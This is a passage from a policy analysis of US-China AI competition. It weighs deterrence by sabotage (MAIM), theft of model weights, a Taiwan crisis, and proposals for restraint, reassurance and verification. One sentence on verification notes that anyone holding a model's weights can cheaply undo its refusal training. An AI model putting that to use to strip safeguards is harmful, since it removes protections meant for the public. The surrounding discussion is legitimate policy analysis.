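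If an attack might fail, the threat of one may not deter a state. In a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that a state loses about as much by halting its project as by being attacked, since it loses the project either way. Suppose superintelligence would be worth 10 to a state, finishing the project would cost another 1, and an attack would stop it 80 per cent of the time. Carrying on is worth 1 on average and giving up is worth nothing, so the state carries on. To deter it, a rival would need to be more than 90 per cent sure of stopping the project, or threaten other damage worth more than 1. Abecassis thinks MAIM would need such wider threats, which are more likely to lead to war.

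Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if the rival carries on. The rival has to divert money from research to defence, and it may avoid a recursion if that is the method most likely to provoke an attack. If it ignores every warning, others at least learn how determined it is. This is a reasonable case that MAIM has some benefit, but that is a much weaker claim than saying nobody would dare to seek dominance.

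Sabotage could still help a follower, because the American lead is short enough that a six-month delay could remove most or all of it. But the United States could slow the follower in return. If the leader was six months ahead and sabotage halved the pace on both sides, the follower would need a year to reach the leader's present position, and the gap in ability would be no smaller. The main benefit would be extra time to make AI safe or reach an agreement.

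A finished model is even harder to destroy, because its owner can keep copies of the weights in several places. An attacker would therefore have to strike during training, when it would know least about what the model could do, or destroy so many chips that the owner could run only a few copies. The owner could also move chips from commercial work to its most important project. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block supplies of the best AI hardware for months or years, but that would not affect chips already in use.

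A state that is behind may gain more from stealing a rival's model weights than from attacking its AI programme. Wildeford and Delaney think China could probably steal an American model, and that doing so would keep China competitive and make an American monopoly less likely. A defender of MAIM replied in the comments on their essay that theft is arguably a way of maiming a project, because it narrows the gap between the two states.

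The state leading in AI may find it hard to guard against both theft and attack. Katzke and Futerman note that tight security would probably mean concentrating a project in very few places, where a single attack could do much more harm. Spreading the project out would make it harder to destroy but give thieves more targets. Hendrycks and Khoja think that if theft and sabotage both became impossible, countries with weak AI industries, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war.

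### Would a nuclear power take the risk?

An attack on a nuclear-armed state is dangerous even if the attacker means it to be limited. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the Trump administration's 2018 review of nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on an American data centre would be riskier still. China's leaders might therefore decide that attacking is more dangerous than accepting the chance of American domination. In the earlier model, too, a small chance of nuclear war outweighed the fear of a permanent lead.

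Rehman and colleagues also object that a threat to sabotage another country's AI is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja call it self-defence because they regard a bid for total dominance as the real aggression. They expect other governments to accept this view eventually, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. But a government that attacked before opinion changed would look like the aggressor, and its victim would have wide support for retaliating.

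Defenders of MAIM rely on small attacks to avoid this danger, but better cybersecurity could remove that option. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), warn that if AI projects became very resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattacks, only missile threats would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks's proposal that states leave their projects open to sabotage makes more sense given this risk, but a state that did so would have to trust its rivals not to take advantage.

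Delaney is one of the few writers to put numbers on all this. He works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and considers a case in which the United States leads and China has to decide whether to attack:

- He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to bring down the Communist Party or end China's standing as a great power.
- If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months, through anything from cyberattacks to nuclear weapons.
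- If it did, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down.

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM would work roughly as Hendrycks and his co-authors predict. The same figures imply a 17 per cent chance that China would attack and the United States would not back down. Delaney thinks American voters would care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China, but their leaders might fear looking weak. They might also think China was bluffing, since it has issued many "final warnings" that were followed by little action.

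Delaney's figures are personal judgements, and they seem to imply a much higher risk than Burdette and Demelash's finding that war is unlikely. The two are partly compatible, because Delaney counts successful cyberattacks that might never lead to war.

Rendall and colleagues likewise doubt that either country would go to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something ostensibly harmless, and they are unsure that cyberattacks would work. A rival might not see a private company's AI project as harmless, though, even if training a model looks more harmless than building missiles. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, as a sign of American state power.

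On the other side, Rendall and colleagues recall that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. Leaders will evidently accept terrible risks, but that crisis was easier to resolve than one over AI would be. American aircraft had photographed the missiles, so both governments knew what the dispute was about. Kennedy chose a naval blockade over bombing, which gave both sides time to negotiate. The Soviet Union could then ship the missiles home while the Americans watched. A state that promised to stop an AI project would have no such way to prove it, because the weights and the knowledge would remain. For reasons like these, other writers, including Mazarr in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* and Frelinger and Mueller (2026) in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would rather rely on restraint and resilience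 than on threats.

### Taiwan's chip factories

China could set back American AI without attacking American territory. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims the island. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war.

China's leaders want Taiwan for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. If they also came to fear an American AI monopoly, they would have a further reason to blockade the island, because a blockade would cut American laboratories off from their main source of chips. It would badly damage China's economy, but China's AI programme would suffer less than America's because Washington already denies China most of the best chips made in Taiwan. Successful export controls therefore also weaken one of China's reasons to leave Taiwan's chip factories alone.

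Cutting off Taiwan would do little to stop an American breakthrough that was months away. American data centres would keep the chips they already had, and TSMC has begun making some advanced chips in Arizona. Losing Taiwan's supply would hurt much more in a race lasting several years, as each new generation of models needed more computing power. So the attack would work best if the American lead was growing slowly, but China would then also have the most time to find a safer response.

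A war over Taiwan could also lead to attacks on AI projects that neither side had planned. Delaney thinks strikes on AI infrastructure in the United States would seem less outlandish once the United States and China were already fighting. Both would already be suffering many of the consequences of war, so attacking a data centre would bring fewer new ones. If Beijing blockaded Taiwan for political reasons, Washington might also mistake the blockade for an attempt to cripple American AI.

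### Sabotage between rivalry and crisis

If states attack each other's AI, they will probably begin in secret. Governments already treat cyberattacks as a normal part of rivalry, as Delaney notes, while a missile strike on another country's civilian AI project would break with all accepted practice. A saboteur can deny responsibility, and the victim can hold back without looking weak in public. An open attack would probably cause greater and longer-lasting damage, but it would put the victim's leaders under great pressure to respond.

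Secrecy makes sabotage less useful as a threat. Hendrycks and Khoja say that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) does not require the victim to know who attacked, because the risk of sabotage makes a project less attractive whoever the saboteur is. But they also want early attacks to show a rival that it has crossed a line. A government can't learn that from damage it blames on a criminal, a third country or a faulty chip, so the attacker has to give up some deniability.

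Sabotage also makes it harder to tell when an ordinary rivalry has become a crisis. Leaders in a crisis consider sabotage because they fear for their state's survival and think time is short, but spy agencies prepare for it without those pressures. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that preparing to disrupt a rival's technology is part of these agencies' job even when little is at stake. An intruder who can copy files from a network can often damage it too, so a state that discovers one may not know whether the intruder came to steal secrets or to wait for an order to do damage.

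An attacker's purpose is a better clue than its methods to whether it sees the competition as a crisis. A state benefits from stealing a model however fast AI is advancing, but ruining a training run mainly gains it time, so repeated attempts at sabotage would suggest that it thinks the next few months matter a great deal. Even that would not be conclusive, because export controls also gain time, and the United States has used them for years without treating the competition as a crisis.

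Hidden sabotage could also lead to a war over something else. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had compromised its systems, so both sides might expect to win. The rival could correct the mistake by revealing the sabotage, but it would then lose its advantage because the victim would repair its systems.

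## Which policies make sense under either expectation?

A government has to choose its AI policy before it knows how fast AI will improve or how long a lead will last. It must decide whether to sell chips, how much research to pay for and what to tell its rivals. A choice that suits one expectation can do harm if the other proves right.

### Eight scenarios

Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman, a law student who used to build AI systems for the American government, offer a way to organize these choices in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*. They ask three yes-or-no questions:

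- Will AI reach superintelligence, which they define as AI that far outpaces people and can improve itself? The alternative is "bounded and jagged" AI, which excels at some tasks, struggles with others and runs into limits for a while.
- Are breakthroughs hard to copy? Copying is easy if rivals can steal weights, distil models or get good results from older chips. It is hard if they also need the leader's hardware, data and skilled people.
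- Is China racing to the frontier? If not, it is concentrating on putting AI to use and expects to copy American advances later.

The answers combine into eight scenarios. China is racing in both scenarios below, so the advice differs only because of pace and spread.

| | Superintelligence, hard to copy | Bounded AI, easy to copy |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Tighten export controls as far as Washington can enforce them | Controls help less, and in extreme cases could hold back American systems abroad |
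| Spending | Consider a second Manhattan Project | Innovate at least as fast as China, and finance data centres and networks in other countries |
| Secrecy | Guard weights, training data and data centres | Release or widely license safe versions of key systems |
| Diplomacy | Work with China against loss of control, and with allies on export controls | Persuade other countries to run on American systems |

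The advice on spending reverses completely only if China is not racing either. Sullivan and Feldman think that the security case for public spending would then be weaker and that companies would invest based on what they expected to earn. They compare this scenario to the contest over 5G mobile networks.

Trump's decision to let China buy H200 chips looks very different under the two expectations. If superintelligence is coming and is hard to copy, he offered a rival one of the few things it could not easily make. If AI is bounded and easy to copy, a ban would have taken customers from Nvidia and delayed China very little.

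### What they recommend in most scenarios

Sullivan and Feldman think a few priorities hold in most of the eight scenarios, though their relative importance varies:

- computing power, including the electricity to run it
- robotics and advanced manufacturing
- basic research and skilled people, including immigrants
- managing the risks of accidents, misuse and loss of control
- spreading American AI systems abroad
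- working with allies

Hardly anyone in Washington would object to this list, partly because it leaves out the hardest choices. The United States needs computing power in every scenario, but whether it should sell any to China depends on the scenario.

For those choices, Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to pick the scenario they think most likely and test each policy against it. Officials should then hedge against the scenarios in which the United States would be most exposed, even if unlikely, and find out which policies they could reverse. Chessen (2026) makes a similar case in *Maintaining Freedom of Action*, a presentation for RAND. He describes seven standard strategies, including a moratorium, deterrence and acceleration, and argues that each relies on unsettled assumptions and that a government loses options if it commits to one too early or too late.

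Reversibility seems to favour withholding chips, because a government can lift a ban but cannot recall chips it has sold. Suppose the United States loses 1 unit by withholding chips for a year if AI proves ordinary, and 6 units by selling them if a lead proves decisive. With these losses, it should withhold them if it thinks the chance of a decisive lead is above about 14 per cent. But a ban can also do permanent damage, because Chinese companies that switch to Huawei may never return to American suppliers. That is less of a concern while Beijing is itself discouraging them from buying Nvidia's chips.

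### Do yes-or-no questions hide the middle?

Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge that their diagram simplifies reality, and suggest that officials assign probabilities to the answers. That helps an official who is unsure which extreme will come true, but it is less useful if the outcome falls between the two.

Most estimates put Chinese models two to eight months behind American ones, and it is unclear whether a lag of that length means the models are easy or hard to copy. The same lag matters more if research speeds up, so an official needs to estimate how fast AI is improving before judging whether copying is easy.

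Some AI abilities may also fit the crisis scenario while others fit ordinary rivalry. A model could be superhuman at finding weaknesses in encryption and mediocre at running a factory. The government might then be right to keep a codebreaking discovery secret while encouraging the same company to sell its model to hospitals across Europe. A framework that gives one answer for all of AI makes such a mixed policy easier to overlook.

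The question about China is also hard to answer, because Beijing's plans emphasize adoption while several Chinese laboratories say they are pursuing AGI. China could also change course, and Sullivan and Feldman expect it to start racing almost overnight if the United States reached superintelligence. They accept that American decisions influence which scenario comes about, but this is a bigger problem for their advice on hedging than they acknowledge, because a Manhattan Project that Washington began as insurance against a Chinese race could easily start one.

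The framework is most useful for finding the source of a disagreement. Two officials who disagree about selling chips to China may differ only on how quickly China could do without those chips.

### Riding out the transition

Frelinger and Mueller set out an "AGI Rideout" strategy, meant to get the United States through the arrival of AGI without a disaster, whatever course AI takes. They want an AI industry that is hard to disrupt and armed forces that can quickly counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. This would reduce both what a rival could gain by attacking and the harm a surprise could do to the United States. The strategy's goal is not to win the AI race or slow it down. Mueller said on RAND's podcast that most of the argument applies to any future AI with similar abilities, so officials need not agree on what counts as AGI.

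Resilience would also help if nobody attacked. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects AI to cause frequent accidents as companies connect it to already complicated systems. In the long run, the benefit minus the damage is then what counts. For example, suppose a leading country gains 10 a year from AI but loses 4 to accidents. A more careful country adopts AI two years later, gains the same 10 and loses only 1. Six years after the leader's adoption, their total net benefits are equal, and from then on the careful country is ahead.

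The main drawback is that the government and companies must pay in advance. Spare data centres are expensive, strict security slows researchers down, and private companies may refuse to pay for protection against a threat they do not believe in. An attacker can also look for whatever remains unprotected, so a partial defence may help very little.

RAND's *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (2026) recommends making resilience the central goal of policy because experts disagree about how fast AI will advance. The argument is strong if AI advances slowly, or if it advances quickly and spreads to criminals and small states. It is weaker if one state could gain a decisive strategic advantage, because the others could not withstand it. A rival that expected the leader to gain such an advantage might even attack sooner, before the leader had finished protecting its laboratories.

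### Promising not to attack

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. This is the opposite of MAIM, in which each threatens to sabotage the other's bid for dominance. Mazarr thinks MAIM rests on a misreading of the Cold War, because nuclear peace depended on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, and constant threats to strike first would have undermined that peace.

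He expects neither government to rely on promises alone. Each would also gather better intelligence on the other's AI, keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind, and prepare its society for AI-enabled attacks and accidents. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) suggests building such mutual restraint on the two countries' 2024 statement that people should control the use of nuclear weapons.

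A state that kept the promise would give up one of its last ways to stop a dangerous project. It also could not be sure its rival was keeping the promise, because sabotage is usually secret. Both states would be tempted to break it, as in Root's model.

Mazarr's answer depends on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no single moment offers one state complete dominance. He concedes that a "single, profound threshold" could change this. The promise is therefore most believable when neither side has much reason to break it. His other measures would still be useful if this central promise failed.

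### Proving that a lead will not be abused

Patell and Guest address the harder case, in which one state may really gain a decisive advantage. They look for ways the United States could convince rivals that it would not use such an advantage to destroy them:

- Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave.
- Congress could demand fuller reports on secret weapons programmes and covert operations, and insist that presidents consult it before any first strike.
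- The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control. It would use them remotely and lose them if it broke its word.
- Engineers might one day build weapons that can fire only in response to an attack.

A 2014 bill on consulting Congress defined a significant conflict as combat by members of the armed forces that was expected to last more than a week. That definition could miss an AI-run first strike, which might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour.

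Even a sincere promise may not be enough, because the next president might break it. Patell and Guest show that a rival will hold back only if it thinks the chance of a broken promise is no greater than the harm from war divided by the harm from being dominated. If war would do the rival 10 units of harm and domination 100, it can tolerate a 10 per cent chance that the United States will turn aggressive.

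A rival is easier to reassure when it is unsure whether the United States will gain such power. If it sees only a one-in-four chance of that, it can tolerate a 40 per cent chance of aggression. The promise also need not last forever if the rival expects to catch up.

Some of these measures are easy to adopt, but the convincing ones are not. Chips held abroad would deter an aggressive president only if losing them outweighed the gains from domination, and a state with overwhelming power might take them back. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that today's United States would accept such limits on its sovereignty. New rules for AI weapons might also alarm rivals by leading them to expect the weapons soon.

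Verification is the most serious obstacle. An inspector would have to confirm that Washington had declared all its models and that none of them could help it dominate others. Anyone with a model's weights can also cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests, so an inspection might be out of date within days.

### A cartel for military AI

Vaynman and Volpe, in the volume edited by Mitre and colleagues, propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI visibly different from civilian AI. They do not try to limit AI itself, because inspectors cannot easily tell the two apart. Members' military systems might carry digital watermarks, run on special chips and separate networks, and record their reasoning in a form auditors could follow. Other countries would have to adopt the same rules to buy military AI from members.

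Governments have created such differences before. In the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos, where they could survive an attack, while space agencies kept liquid-fuelled rockets above ground. This made the missiles easy to tell apart from the space rockets, although neither country did it to help inspectors.

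Vaynman and Volpe expect companies to join for commercial reasons, since armed forces are large customers and can insist that suppliers follow the rules. American chemical companies accepted the treaty banning chemical weapons partly because staying out could have cost them $600 million a year in business. But membership would be risky for armed forces, because auditors might learn how their systems work and an enemy might identify marked systems more easily in a war.

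The cartel is a policy for an ordinary rivalry. Vaynman and Volpe assume that the major powers will reach each milestone at about the same time. They say the cartel can work only if nobody can hide an advantage for long, cheating brings limited gains, and the first state to reach AGI cannot use it to eliminate its rivals. A government that fears a monopoly would also learn little from the markings, because a watermark on a missile's software reveals nothing about an unreleased model doing research in a commercial laboratory.

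### Protect, threaten, reassure

Mueller, in the same volume, describes three ways to discourage a rival from attacking an AI programme. A state can make the attack likely to fail, threaten to punish it, or make peace more attractive. He expects governments to combine all three because each has gaps.

Protection may not deter an attack if the attacker loses very little by trying. On the scale used earlier, a rival's permanent lead would be a loss of 4.05 for a state. A cyberattack with a 5 per cent chance of preventing that loss is worth about 0.2, so if launching it means a loss of only 0.05, the state will try it even though it will probably fail.

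A threat of retaliation could deter an attack, but only if the victim can tell who attacked. If retaliation would inflict a loss of 1 on the attacker and the victim identifies attackers one time in ten, the threat adds 0.1 to the attacker's expected loss, and the attack is still worthwhile. If the victim identifies them half the time, the threat adds 0.5, and the attack is no longer worthwhile. Mueller therefore considers better ways to trace attacks desirable in any strategy. He also warns that threatening to destroy the attacker's own AI may not be enough, because a state that is losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own programme to destroy the leader's.

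Reassurance could include joint research, shared technology or more openness about what the leader intends. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well. Reassurance will take time, because a state cannot change a reputation for aggression with a few speeches, and its rivals will pay more attention to what it does. He thinks reassurance is harder between Washington and Beijing than with other countries.

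He also recommends that the leading state stop exaggerating what AGI will do for its armed forces, which would take almost no resources. But AI companies have more influence over expectations about AGI than the American government does, and the companies want to impress investors.

### Secrecy or openness?

These proposals conflict most over what a state should hide. Strict secrecy protects a lead from theft and sabotage, but leaves rivals to assume the worst. Openness can reassure them, as Kreps hopes, but also helps them catch up and shows them what to attack.

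Mazarr's plan contains both sides of this conflict, because he wants the United States to be open about its intentions but also to hide and disperse parts of its AI industry so that nobody can destroy it. Patell and Guest want proof that no secret model exists, and hidden data centres would make that impossible. Their idea of keeping chips abroad also conflicts with AGI Rideout, because it deliberately leaves the United States with something to lose.

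Governments can reduce the conflict by choosing carefully what to reveal. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace, for example, did not reveal the company's methods. Such openness discloses little sensitive information, though news of a rival's faster progress is unlikely to be reassuring.

States can also protect AI with spare capacity instead of concealment. Mueller thinks most resilience measures do little to threaten anyone. Spare data centres may be an exception, because a suspicious rival could see them as extra computing power for the race. Better backups, repair crews and tools for tracing attacks would be harder to misread, so they are the safest place to start.

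### When should a government change course?

Sullivan and Feldman want intelligence agencies to track the pace of AI, the speed at which others copy it and China's investment. The evidence available in late 2026 suggests some more specific things to watch:

| What to watch | Late 2026 | Towards a lasting monopoly | Towards ordinary rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch-up time on private tests | Months | Grows with each generation of models | Stays level or shrinks |
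| Pace of research | About doubled at Anthropic | Keeps accelerating at several companies | Levels off as chips or experiments run short |
| AI's ability to choose experiments | Poor | Needs little human help | Still depends on people |
| Sale of the best models | Sometimes delayed | Companies keep them for themselves | Companies sell them soon after training |

Each sign could mislead. If Chinese companies began holding back their best models, the measured gap would widen even though China had not fallen behind. A company might stop selling a model because it was dangerous or too expensive to run. Officials should look for several signs together, and for evidence that a gap in months is also becoming a larger gap in ability.

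They should also ask how much each sign should change their estimates. Suppose a government puts the chance of a lasting monopoly at 10 per cent, then sees a sign that is four times as likely if a monopoly is coming as if it is not. Its estimate should rise to about 31 per cent. A second, independent sign of the same strength would raise it to 64 per cent. But METR's study and the forecasts based on it should not count as two independent signs.

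China's behaviour is a different kind of evidence. If Beijing gave most of its best chips to one laboratory and stopped its companies from releasing models, Washington would have to take the change seriously even if China's leaders were wrong about the technology.

Governments should respond first with steps they can undo, such as suspending chip sales or tightening security at laboratories. Officials need to prepare these steps in advance, since even the AI Futures Project changed its forecasts by years within months. Sullivan and Feldman recommend having a plan ready for each of their eight scenarios.

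Rivals will also be watching for signs. If Washington suddenly stopped all chip sales and closed its laboratories to foreigners, Beijing might conclude that an American breakthrough was near. Washington could reduce that danger by explaining in advance what would prompt such steps. It could do this through the planned channel for AI incidents, if the two governments get it working.
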